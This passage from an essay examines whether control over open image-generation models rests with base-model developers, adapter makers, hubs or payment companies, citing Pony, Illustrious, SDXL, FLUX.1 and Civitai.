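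Adapters hardly need to be shared, which limits the power of hubs. If a hub deletes one, someone with 20 pictures and a gaming graphics card can train another at home for less than a dollar in electricity. This works well for a single subject, but people without a suitable card depend on hosted trainers, and everyone needs a developer to have published a base model first. Many people can therefore add things to a model, but this gives them much less than control of it.

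### Does control stay with those who can pay?

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Only a few people and companies can pay for base models and large full fine-tunes.
2. Everyone else builds on what they release.
3. Those who build on a model can't change the choices already made in it.

Premise 1 is right about Chroma and most base models, but too strong for fine-tunes in general. fpgaminer is a hobbyist, and Yandex's fine-tune of SDXL on a small curated dataset would cost about $260 in rented computing. At that level, a lack of skill and free time may exclude more people than a lack of money.

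Premise 2 is well supported by adapter makers' preference for Pony and Illustrious over SDXL itself.

As stated, the argument fails at premise 3. Pony's users put artists' styles back, and FLUX.1's users added sexual content within months. People can also switch models, as adapter makers did when they moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Pony and then to Illustrious. No developer could make them stay or take back a file they had downloaded.

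A defender could reply that people can only undo a choice if they notice it. A missing artist is easy to notice because typing the name has no effect. AstraliteHeart's idea of a good picture is much harder to notice, especially for users whose prompts got the top score tag automatically. Switching to another base model doesn't help much, because its developer probably made similar choices, such as training on tags.

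I find this reply convincing for defaults and vocabulary, but not for anything a user can name and collect pictures of. A few developers decide what a model draws when users ask for nothing specific, but they have much less power over someone who wants a particular thing and will spend an evening on it.

Both arguments also depend on the assumption that whoever can pay for training has control. But in 2025, the payment companies that dealt with Civitai had more influence than any developer over which models it offered, even though they trained no models themselves.
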